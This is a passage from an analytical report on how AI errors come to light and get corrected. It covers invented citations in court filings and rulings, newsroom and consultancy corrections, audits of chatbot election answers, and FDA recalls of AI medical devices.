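A real fall in invented references would also remove the one kind of AI error that auditors can easily count. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet findings the "tip of the iceberg" and considers AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete the bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues think that real papers cited for claims they do not contain are more common than invented ones. Someone has to read both the citing and the cited paper to find these errors,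 and no method yet does that reliably for millions of references.

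## Court orders about invented citations

A party to a lawsuit gains by finding a fabricated citation in the other side's filing, whereas readers of a scientific paper seldom gain anything by finding one. Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, so if a cited decision does not exist, the argument loses its support and the judge may penalise whoever cited it. Judges also have reason to check citations, because their rulings may rest on them. A ruling that mentions a fabricated citation becomes a public record of the error.

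### From a brief to a database entry

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such rulings, describes one of the first, *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal decisions through their legal research subscription, so they used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist.

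The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and said so. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) recounts that the judge then ordered the claimant's lawyers to provide copies and scheduled a hearing on possible penalties. The claimant's lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty for bad faith. According to the judge's opinion, the brief dates from 1 March and the airline's objection from 15 March, so the detection lag was two weeks and the disclosure lag was 99 days.

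A judge who suspects an invented citation often issues an order to show cause, requiring the filer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. In a California case, the lawyers responded with a revised brief that still contained false citations, and the judge struck the briefs from the record. A Utah lawyer had to pay the other side's fees, refund the client and give $1,000 to a legal non-profit. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 resolved US cases involving lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the error suffered serious consequences much less often.

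### Why opponents check, and when they don't

Lawyers who find invented citations in an opponent's filing can be awarded money and gain an advantage in the case. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that awarded fees to the plaintiff's lawyer and let the defendant refile its motion only if it removed the invented cases without replacing them.

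Even so, opposing lawyers sometimes miss fabricated citations. In the California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court itself discovered that 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and it denied the other side its legal fees. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025) describes the denial as a possible sign that courts now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In a New York appeal, judges preparing for oral argument found at least three apparently fictitious cases. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

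A New York judge quoted by Legal Insurrection (2025) pointed out that opponents and courts will often not check a fake case if it supports an uncontroversial statement of law. Checking also costs money. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, note that people without lawyers usually have no access to commercial legal databases, so they are poorly placed to check either side's citations.

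### What the database counts

To qualify for Charlotin's database, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must find or imply that a party relied on invented material. Invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented decisions all count. An opponent's allegation that a citation is fake is not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI itself was only alleged, and calls this "a judgment call". The database does not try to cover fake citations in general.

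The database has grown quickly. Willison (2025) recorded 116 cases on 25 May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave 712 at the end of that December. The database itself showed 1,522 on 30 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, gave 2,184 on 10 October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November.

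No study seems to have counted how often opponents find the fakes and how often judges do. The 50 most recent entries in the copy of 30 May, for decisions dated 19 to 29 May 2026, give little help:

| Feature of the entry | Number out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| The filer had no lawyer | 30 |
| The entry names the AI tool | 6 |
| The only outcome is a warning or admonishment | 17 |
| The court ordered a payment | 5 |
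| The entry lists no outcome | 11 |
| The entry credits an outside source | 22 |
| The entry states who found the error | 1 |

In that one case, a federal court in Delaware found the invented citation on its own. The entries also omit filing dates, so calculating the lags requires opening each court file.

The credits show how much the count depends on who is looking for cases. Robert reports that entries come from referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. One contributor supplied 12 of the 50 entries, and a single source supplied all six from Canada. If that source stopped sending cases, invented citations would seem to become rarer in Canada.

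### Whether the cases are declining

The number of cases fell each quarter in 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, according to Robert. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) says the cases "keep growing", but it cites the database's running total, which rises even when there are fewer new cases each quarter.

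Late additions probably explain part of the fall. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then, which raised the pre-2026 count by about a third. If the latest quarters grow in the same way, the drop from the second quarter to the third could disappear. Judges may also have stopped remarking on every invented citation.

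In the best experiment on the models themselves, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They did not test the models that lawyers were using by late 2026, so the experiment can't show how often those models make the same errors.

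### Which lawyers get caught

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, covers the 114 US cases in the database up to 7 October 2025 in which a lawyer or paralegal filed the faulty material. That count excludes a duplicate and two miscoded cases. Pfefferkorn read the court orders to identify the lawyers and looked up the size of their firms.

Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the errors in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%. The rest were in matters such as bankruptcy, where neither label fit. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. Tools from Westlaw, a legal research service, came second with six.

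Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That describes the lawyers who get caught, who may differ from the lawyers who make the errors. A large firm has more staff to check both its own briefs before filing and the other side's, so a solo lawyer who sues a large firm's client faces closer checking by opponents than the firm's lawyers do. The 114 cases can't establish whether small practices file more invented citations or are caught more often, because nobody knows how many briefs each kind of firm wrote with AI.

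The analysis left out 160 cases in which people represented themselves. Such people remain the largest group, accounting for 885 of the 1,492 United States entries (59%) in Vaquill's October 2026 count. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* reports that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had a self-represented party. The comparison is loose because the database also covers state courts, but people without lawyers seem to be over-represented.

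### Errors that AI may not have made

Of the 50 sampled entries, 39 list the AI tool only as "Implied". An invented case with an invented quotation is good evidence that someone used a chatbot because, according to Liu and colleagues, such fabrications were rare before language models. Wrong quotations and misattributed holdings are weaker evidence, because people make those mistakes too.

In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, the court and the defence lawyers spotted faulty citations that looked AI-generated. After months of investigation and a hearing, the judge concluded that nobody had used generative AI. A paralegal had been drafting the brief, according to Above the Law (2026). Few courts will put that much effort into finding the cause, and they don't need to, because lawyers must verify their citations whatever tool they use.

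On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal but did not determine the cause. The lawyer could not explain them and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the company Axis Intelligence's tracker of AI incidents still listed generative AI as the system involved.

### Failures that leave no ruling

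Many invented citations never reach a written decision. A lawyer who hears about the error from the other side may withdraw the brief before the judge reads it, the parties may settle, or the judge may deal with the matter aloud at a hearing. Other invented citations may be addressed only in orders that no searchable database carries. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so differences between countries partly reflect what their courts publish.

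The number of court filings prepared with AI is also unknown. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides about 955 documented US cases by roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. Clio warns that the 955 include only errors that somebody caught, and that the 40 million include filings made without AI. The error rate of AI-assisted briefs could therefore be far higher.

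Auditors could better estimate how often briefs contain invented citations by checking a random sample, as others have done with the reference lists of scientific papers. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do the checking, using 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs. They inserted errors into half of the excerpts from briefs. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. Both systems would raise a larger share of false alarms in practice, because errors are less common in ordinary briefs than in the test.

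Free case databases are also incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models in the test, wrongly flagged 66% of the genuine citations that were missing from the free database CourtListener. Subtle errors are hard to detect even when the case is available. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) found that models caught at least 93% of citations to the wrong case but only 37% to 61% of wrong page references in court opinions. An automated audit would therefore count invented cases fairly well, but not real cases that do not support the argument.

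### Invented citations in judges' own rulings

Judges and their staff use AI as well. Althouse (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report on a study in which over 60% of surveyed judges said they had used AI in their work.

In 2025 Judge Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case after lawyers noticed made-up quotations and misstated outcomes (Weatherbed, *Errors found in US judge's withdrawn decision stink of AI*). An intern had used generative AI against the judge's policy. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to draft an order dated 20 July 2025, and the court issued it before anyone checked it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, printed both judges' explanations. Fifteen months after the Mississippi order, a federal appeals court vacated an injunction Wingate had entered in the case and reassigned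 the case to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

Invented citations can also enter a ruling through the parties, because American judges often ask one side to draft the order. A Georgia divorce order, which the husband's lawyer apparently drafted, relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife appealed, and the husband's side defended the order with 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court vacated the order on 30 June 2025, as Akron Legal News (2025) reports.

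In each of these cases the ruling was scrutinized because someone had a stake in challenging it. That protection failed in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over visits to a family dog. The ex-wife's lawyer cited two invented cases, and the ex-husband's lawyer did not notice and repeated them in the draft order that the court then signed. The ex-husband did not object until the appeal, and the judges held that he had forfeited the right to do so and upheld the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that the appeals court fined the lawyer who had cited the cases $5,000 and warned judges to verify authorities before signing.

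Experts disagree about how many such rulings go unnoticed. In *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, one expert told Ars Technica that courts will probably miss many. Peter Henderson, one of the Princeton researchers behind the citation-checking test, expected only a few to go unnoticed, because opponents generally flag them. His argument is stronger for briefs than for rulings. A brief always goes to a judge, but a court reviews a ruling only if the losing side can afford to appeal and does so in time. Rulings of a country's highest court usually can't be appealed, so an invented citation there would stay until the judges or an outside reader noticed it.

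## Corrections by news outlets, consultancies and governments

Courts record invented citations because a judge has to deal with them, but a newspaper, consultancy or government department that publishes an AI error usually decides for itself whether to correct it and how much to tell readers about the cause. Correction policies differ, so similar errors can leave very different records, or none.

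Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI mistakes by news outlets, *AI in journalism*, for Press Gazette, a British trade publication. By 13 October 2026 it had 33 entries: two from 2023, none from 2024, ten from 2025 and 21 from 2026. Newsrooms surely made some AI mistakes in 2024, so the gap probably reflects what Press Gazette happened to collect.

Only about ten of the entries concern an AI tool that got a fact, quotation or picture wrong. More involve invented authors or experts, where someone used AI to deceive an editor and the software did roughly what that person wanted. In most of the rest, a journalist left a chatbot's remarks in the text or a contributor broke the publication's rule against using AI.

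### Who notices, and how long a correction takes

Eleven cases on the list have dates good enough to estimate the time from publication to correction or removal.

| Outlet and date of action | Problem | Who noticed | Time taken | Notice mentions AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wired, 2025 | Invented freelance author | Staff, after an odd payment request | "Soon after publication" | Only a later statement does |
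| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, October 2025 | Quotes that were probably fabricated | Rival outlet | 1–2 months | No |
| The Guardian, late 2025 | Suspect essay by the same freelancer | Rival outlet | About a month | No |
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Invented quotes | Not stated | 2 days | Yes |
| Crikey, March 2026 | Contributor used ChatGPT | A reader, who is an AI professor | 1 day | Yes |
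| New York Times, March 2026 | Book review with passages from another review | A reader | 1–3 months | Yes |
| Mississippi Free Press, April 2026 | AI-written column by an invented author | Staff, after a mismatched invoice | Under a month | No |
| New York Times, May 2026 | AI summary printed as a politician's words | Not stated | Over two weeks | Yes |
| The Telegraph, May 2026 | Chatbot's editing suggestion left in a story | Not stated | "Shortly after publication" | No notice reported |
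| Science, September 2026 | Author impersonating a real journalist | The journalist | About 3 months | No |
| Cleveland.com, September 2026 | Reporter's name on a story she did not write | The reporter | About a week | No |

These times are much shorter than the 2.4 years a scientific retraction usually takes but, like retraction times, they exclude errors that nobody has noticed yet. One article by the freelancer in the Guardian case appeared on the site Outrider in 2024 and stayed up until late 2025.

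Corrections took longest when readers could see nothing wrong. Readers can spot a stray chatbot remark, but an article by a fake author may look normal. The clearest recent example is a story on how the heartbeat affects the brain, published by the news section of *Science*. The author claimed to be Caroline Williams, an established British freelancer, and used only email to deal with the editors and the people quoted. About three months later, the editors saw posts in which the real Williams warned of an impostor. On 16 September 2026 they replaced the story with a note. They had found no specific errors, but two of the quotes had already appeared in other writers' stories. According to Tobitt, the impostor seemingly used AI. The note does not mention this, perhaps because the editors could establish the impersonation more easily than the use of a chatbot.

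Tobitt makes clear who noticed the problem in 19 of the 33 entries. Rival journalists found nine, readers found four, people whose names or work the outlets had misused found three, and the outlets' own staff found two. OpenAI found the remaining one when it traced almost 100 planted articles to ChatGPT accounts in Iran. The list almost certainly understates the share that staff catch, because it mostly omits errors stopped before publication, whereas a reporter who catches a rival's error writes a story about it.

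### What happens when an outlet checks everything

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using an in-house AI tool to draft short explainers on personal finance. In January 2023, after critics pointed out factual errors in one of them, CNET's editors audited all 77 and issued corrections on 41, or 53%. Without the audit, the public record might have shown only one correction.

Connie Guglielmo, then the editor-in-chief, wrote that only a small number of the stories behind the 53% figure needed substantial correction. Others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording, which few readers would complain about. Nobody checked 77 human-written explainers in the same way, so the audit can't show how many of the faults came from using AI.

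Later cases also grew after further checks. Business Insider first removed two essays by an invented freelancer, then searched its archive and raised the total to 38. In the Netherlands, the journalist Menno van den Bos found unverifiable quotes in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who had summarised documents with chatbots. Van den Bos also contacted people whose quotes looked wrong, and one of them describes this in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch admitted that in late 2025 he had noticed AI-generated quotes in two articles and had not corrected them. He didn't disclose them for several months, and the delay might have been much longer without an outside check.

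### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that do not exist and alerted the press, according to Fortune (2025).

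Letters and emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show that it received a journalist's questions on 22 August and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day. One reference was to a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that it did not exist. Deloitte apologised to the department and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations.

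In a fuller explanation to the Finance department on 2 September, Deloitte said that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. Six days later the employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it AI was the cause. It also demanded the return of the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.

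Deloitte sent corrected files on 26 September, and the department posted the new version on Friday 3 October. Detection therefore took at most 49 days from the date of the report, and correction took 42 days from when the department learned of the problem.

The corrected report mentions AI, but for a different task. Deloitte's covering letter lists repairs to footnotes, references and the summary of the court case, without giving a cause. It then describes a note added to the methodology that Deloitte had used a language model in the technical part of the review, which the department had approved. BusinessNow.mt reported this disclosure alongside the citation errors, and a reader could easily take the model's use as the explanation for the errors. Deloitte's explanation to Finance became available through the document release.

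The notice also played down the changes as a "small number of corrections to references and footnotes", as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. NDTV reported that the new version removed over a dozen fictitious references and footnotes. Rudge objected that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more others, which suggested that the original claims had never been based on a particular source. Deloitte said its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Scientific papers raise the same problem when their authors replace fake references but leave every claim unchanged.

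### More cases from consultancies and governments

A month after the refund, Deloitte faced similar allegations in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a provincial healthcare report that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents, which it withdrew about eight months later. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that the report's account of their AI projects was wrong, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). Employees on those projects could have spotted the errors immediately, so presumably few had read the report.

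More cases emerged in the second half of 2026. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) concerns marketing material for PwC's Middle East business. Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, describes allegations of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies. No client can demand a refund for a free marketing report, so a firm has less reason to correct one before a journalist asks about it.

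An accusation in New Zealand is potentially more serious because it concerns the figures themselves. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, reports that Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, said AI had generated "large chunks" of a Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. The report's errors included counting staff twice and overstating expenses by $21.5 million. People also make such mistakes, and the mayor's statement does not establish that AI made these.

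Governments also publish AI errors, as West Midlands Police did with its invented football match. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents. There seems to be no equivalent of the Press Gazette list for consultancies or governments, so not even a rough count of who notices these errors is possible.

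### Silent edits, vague notices and deleted pages

A **silent edit** is a change made to a published text without notifying readers. The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI system to produce new versions of its reporters' stories. CJR describes an error in one of these articles that the reporters had missed. Somebody later removed the line, but McClatchy published no correction, apparently against its own policy. A McClatchy executive denied there had been a factual error and said an editor had found it unclear which witness a statement came from. Without a correction notice, readers can't tell which account is right. An outsider could detect such edits only by comparing saved copies of a page, and would still have to work out why the text changed.

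Some outlets publish a notice but leave out the cause. The Guardian removed its suspect essay "for editorial standards reasons". The Mississippi Free Press put a similar line on the page, although its opinion editor explained the AI-written column to readers elsewhere. In January 2025 the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar took down a list of the year's best books after one of the novelists complained that it got his plot wrong. It corrected and republished the list without answering his question about AI. The publisher did not admit that AI had written the piece until the broadcaster NOS asked. Only four of the eleven dated cases have a notice that mentions AI, so searching correction notices for the term would miss most of them.

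A search would also return notices about articles with no known factual error. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a draft. Less than two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, and published no such note. The *Financial Times* prohibits AI in the writing process, while the *Journal* has published no rules on it for contributors. Similar conduct therefore led to a notice at only one of the papers, and whether a column received a notice is not evidence of its accuracy.

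Deleting a page can remove the evidence along with the error. Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, reports that Fox News treated an AI-generated video of people complaining about lost food benefits as real. Fox updated the story without apologising and appears to have deleted it later. Copies can survive elsewhere. Reuters withdrew a video of a paraglider after analysts found that some of it was probably AI-generated, but the story stayed up at The New York Times. One of the planted Iranian articles disappeared from a Florida newspaper's site but remained on another's. The most useful response for an overseer is to keep the page and its address, remove or mark the faulty text, and state the cause, as Ars Technica did in its *Editor’s Note* (2026). Incident databases can then pick up the case, as the OECD's monitor did in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated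 Quotes Published* (2026).

### Why chatbot answers rarely get a correction

Apple's news summaries fell between a published article and a private answer. In late 2024 iPhones began combining news alerts into short AI-written summaries, which appeared under the news outlet's name. On 13 December the BBC said it had complained to Apple about a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had published no such story, so it had no article to correct. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025. The suspension left a public record that the feature was withdrawn, but no count of the false summaries or the people who had read them.

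Errors in private chats leave even less of a trace, but outsiders can estimate how common they are by putting users' questions to the chatbots. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR published the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October's data, about 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), about 6% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

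The results varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with answers from Claude's web version and found them similar.

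The companies responded by describing their products. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. OpenAI had already announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now drew on data compiled with election officials. Such changes may prevent later errors, but they don't help a voter who has already received a wrong deadline. In the replies that Bot Mutiny reports, no company mentions notifying those users. NPR, by contrast, publicly corrected its story on the test, which had misstated the employer of a man it quoted.

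Other audits found errors at higher rates. *The Washington Post* had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides, using an address in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that in 48% of cases they failed to say which congressional district the address was in. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

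The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the broadest test of AI assistants' answers to news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously faulty in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The models have since changed, so these figures may not hold for current versions.

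The error rates in these audits are not directly comparable because each team chose its own questions and counted different kinds of failure, such as a missing congressional district, a misattributed source or a wrong polling date. The audits also did not measure how many people received a wrong answer and acted on it.

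## Recalls and adverse event reports for medical devices

Makers of medical devices must report certain failures to a regulator, whereas companies that run chatbots rarely have to tell anyone about a wrong answer. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports it receives, device recalls and a list of the AI devices it has authorised. Researchers can therefore work out what share of these devices has been recalled, which would be impossible for most other uses of AI.

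### From clearance to recall

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 331 of them that year, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. About three quarters were for radiology. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The maker does not have to validate the device prospectively, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 877 of 903 listed devices had taken this route and that only 505 had a reported clinical performance study. The rules also let a maker claim equivalence to a device that has been voluntarily recalled.

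Once a device is on sale, reports of its failures go to MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Manufacturers, importers and certain health facilities must report, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). They have 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if it calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, so most of what the public can read about a device's failures comes from the company that sells it.

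A recall is also mainly the maker's decision. The FDA can order one if the maker fails to act on a danger to health, but seldom does. The legal definition, quoted in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), covers the removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to violate the laws it administers. Because a correction counts, a recalled device may stay in use. For example, the FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026) announces the "correction (recall)" of a breathing machine that could show the wrong statistics for therapy pressure.

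The nearest European equivalent is the **field safety notice**, in which a manufacturer tells users about a corrective action. EU law requires these notices, and national regulators publish them online. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they cover anything from a labelling error to a malfunctioning algorithm.

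The number of notices can change greatly for reasons other than safety. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of studies, cites British figures showing that manufacturers' notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. The regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year, so devices had probably not become twelve times as dangerous. Europe also has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's, as Windecker and colleagues note, so it is hard to calculate a rate of notices per device.

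### How many AI devices makers have recalled

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event gave 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these, covering about 935,000 units. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

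Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Recently cleared devices could explain part of this, because a device cleared in 2023 had no time to have a late recall. Lee and colleagues also used a method that allows for short follow-up, and estimated that 96.6% of devices were still without a recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Recalls still seem to cluster early on these estimates, since 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

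The team then compared the odds of recall, which are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for the rest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6).

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly, but the number of devices in use could also explain these companies' higher odds of recall. Public companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but 98.7% of the recalled units, which suggests that they sell far more of each product. A product in thousands of hospitals has more chances to fail and more people to notice. The analysis adjusted for validation, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for use. Dubin and colleagues had already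 raised this problem for devices in general in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021). The odds ratio for public companies could therefore reflect better detection of failures as much as a higher failure rate.

Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls came after 263 to 1,092 days. To find out which features go with an earlier recall, the researchers fitted this model:

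probability of recall by time *t* = 1 − exp(−(*t*/λ)^α × e^η)

Here λ sets the time scale, and α determines whether the risk of recall rises (α > 1) or falls (α < 1) as a device ages. η is the sum of the effects of the device's features. The team reports each effect as a hazard ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the risk of recall at any moment. Because there were over 30 candidate features and only 43 recalls, the team used a technique that shrinks weak effects towards zero.

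The results are still very uncertain. The clearest was for devices that combine software with hardware, which had 4.45 times the hazard of software alone (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). For devices with no information about clinical studies, the ratio was 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52), so their risk could also be lower. Ren and colleagues counted this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The raw recall rates are more consistent with Lee's result. Makers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one.

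The model's predictions for particular kinds of device are too imprecise to act on. For a typical radiology device with no clinical study, whose maker has issued a European notice about a usage problem, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 48.8%, with an interval from 9.8% to 98.3%. The model's estimates also seem inconsistent with Lee and colleagues' figures, which show the risk of recall falling over time. For a typical device with a clinical study and no reported problems, the estimated probability of recall grows from 0.31% after 30 days to 3.69% after a year, almost in proportion to time, which implies a steady risk.

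### Why the two counts differ

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, while Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices in nearly the same set of products. Most of the difference comes from counting events rather than devices, so either figure could be quoted truthfully. Chen and colleagues also counted events and found 162 among 878 AI devices, with software design as the cause of 42% of those recalls.

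The numbers of recalled devices, 60 and 43, are harder to reconcile. Ren and colleagues took their devices and recalls from Windecker's dataset, which ends on 31 August 2024. Lee and colleagues searched about three months later, but at the rates in Lee's survival figures, that gap would add only about five to eight recalled devices. Lee's list also had 47 more devices, which is odd because Babic and colleagues date the total of 950 to August 2024, the month the shorter list ends.

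The rest of the gap may come from how each team defined a recall. Windecker's table contrasts recalled devices with those "available for clinical use", as if a recall always took a product off the market. Ren and colleagues likewise refer to devices "formally withdrawn from the market". If the dataset left out some products that makers had corrected and kept on sale, it would contain fewer recalled devices than Lee found by searching the whole recall database.

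### Time since clearance and detection lag

It would be easy to read the 458 days as the time it takes to discover that an AI device is faulty. The figure runs from authorisation, however, so it combines three periods:

time from clearance to recall = time until the first failure + detection lag + time from detection to recall

Suppose two devices are both recalled 458 days after clearance. The first gave wrong results from its first day of use, but nobody noticed until day 430. The second worked well until a bad software update on day 440, and a hospital noticed the next day. The detection lag was over 14 months for the first device and one day for the second. A regulator would want to know how the first fault stayed hidden for so long, but the two devices would look identical in both studies.

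Measuring how long a failure went unnoticed and how long the recall then took requires the dates of the first failure, its discovery and the recall. MAUDE has a field for the event date, but Babic and colleagues found it empty in 32% of reports on AI devices, compared with 21.9% for devices in general. There seems to be no study that dates both the first report of a fault and the recall, for AI devices or for medical devices as a whole.

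The closest comparison is with drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of six years between the first reported adverse reaction and the first withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, and a quarter took eight years or more. Drugs whose first report came early were not withdrawn any sooner after that report. The comparison is loose, because a maker can repair software but has to withdraw a harmful drug or restrict its use, but it does show that years can pass between a first report and a decision.

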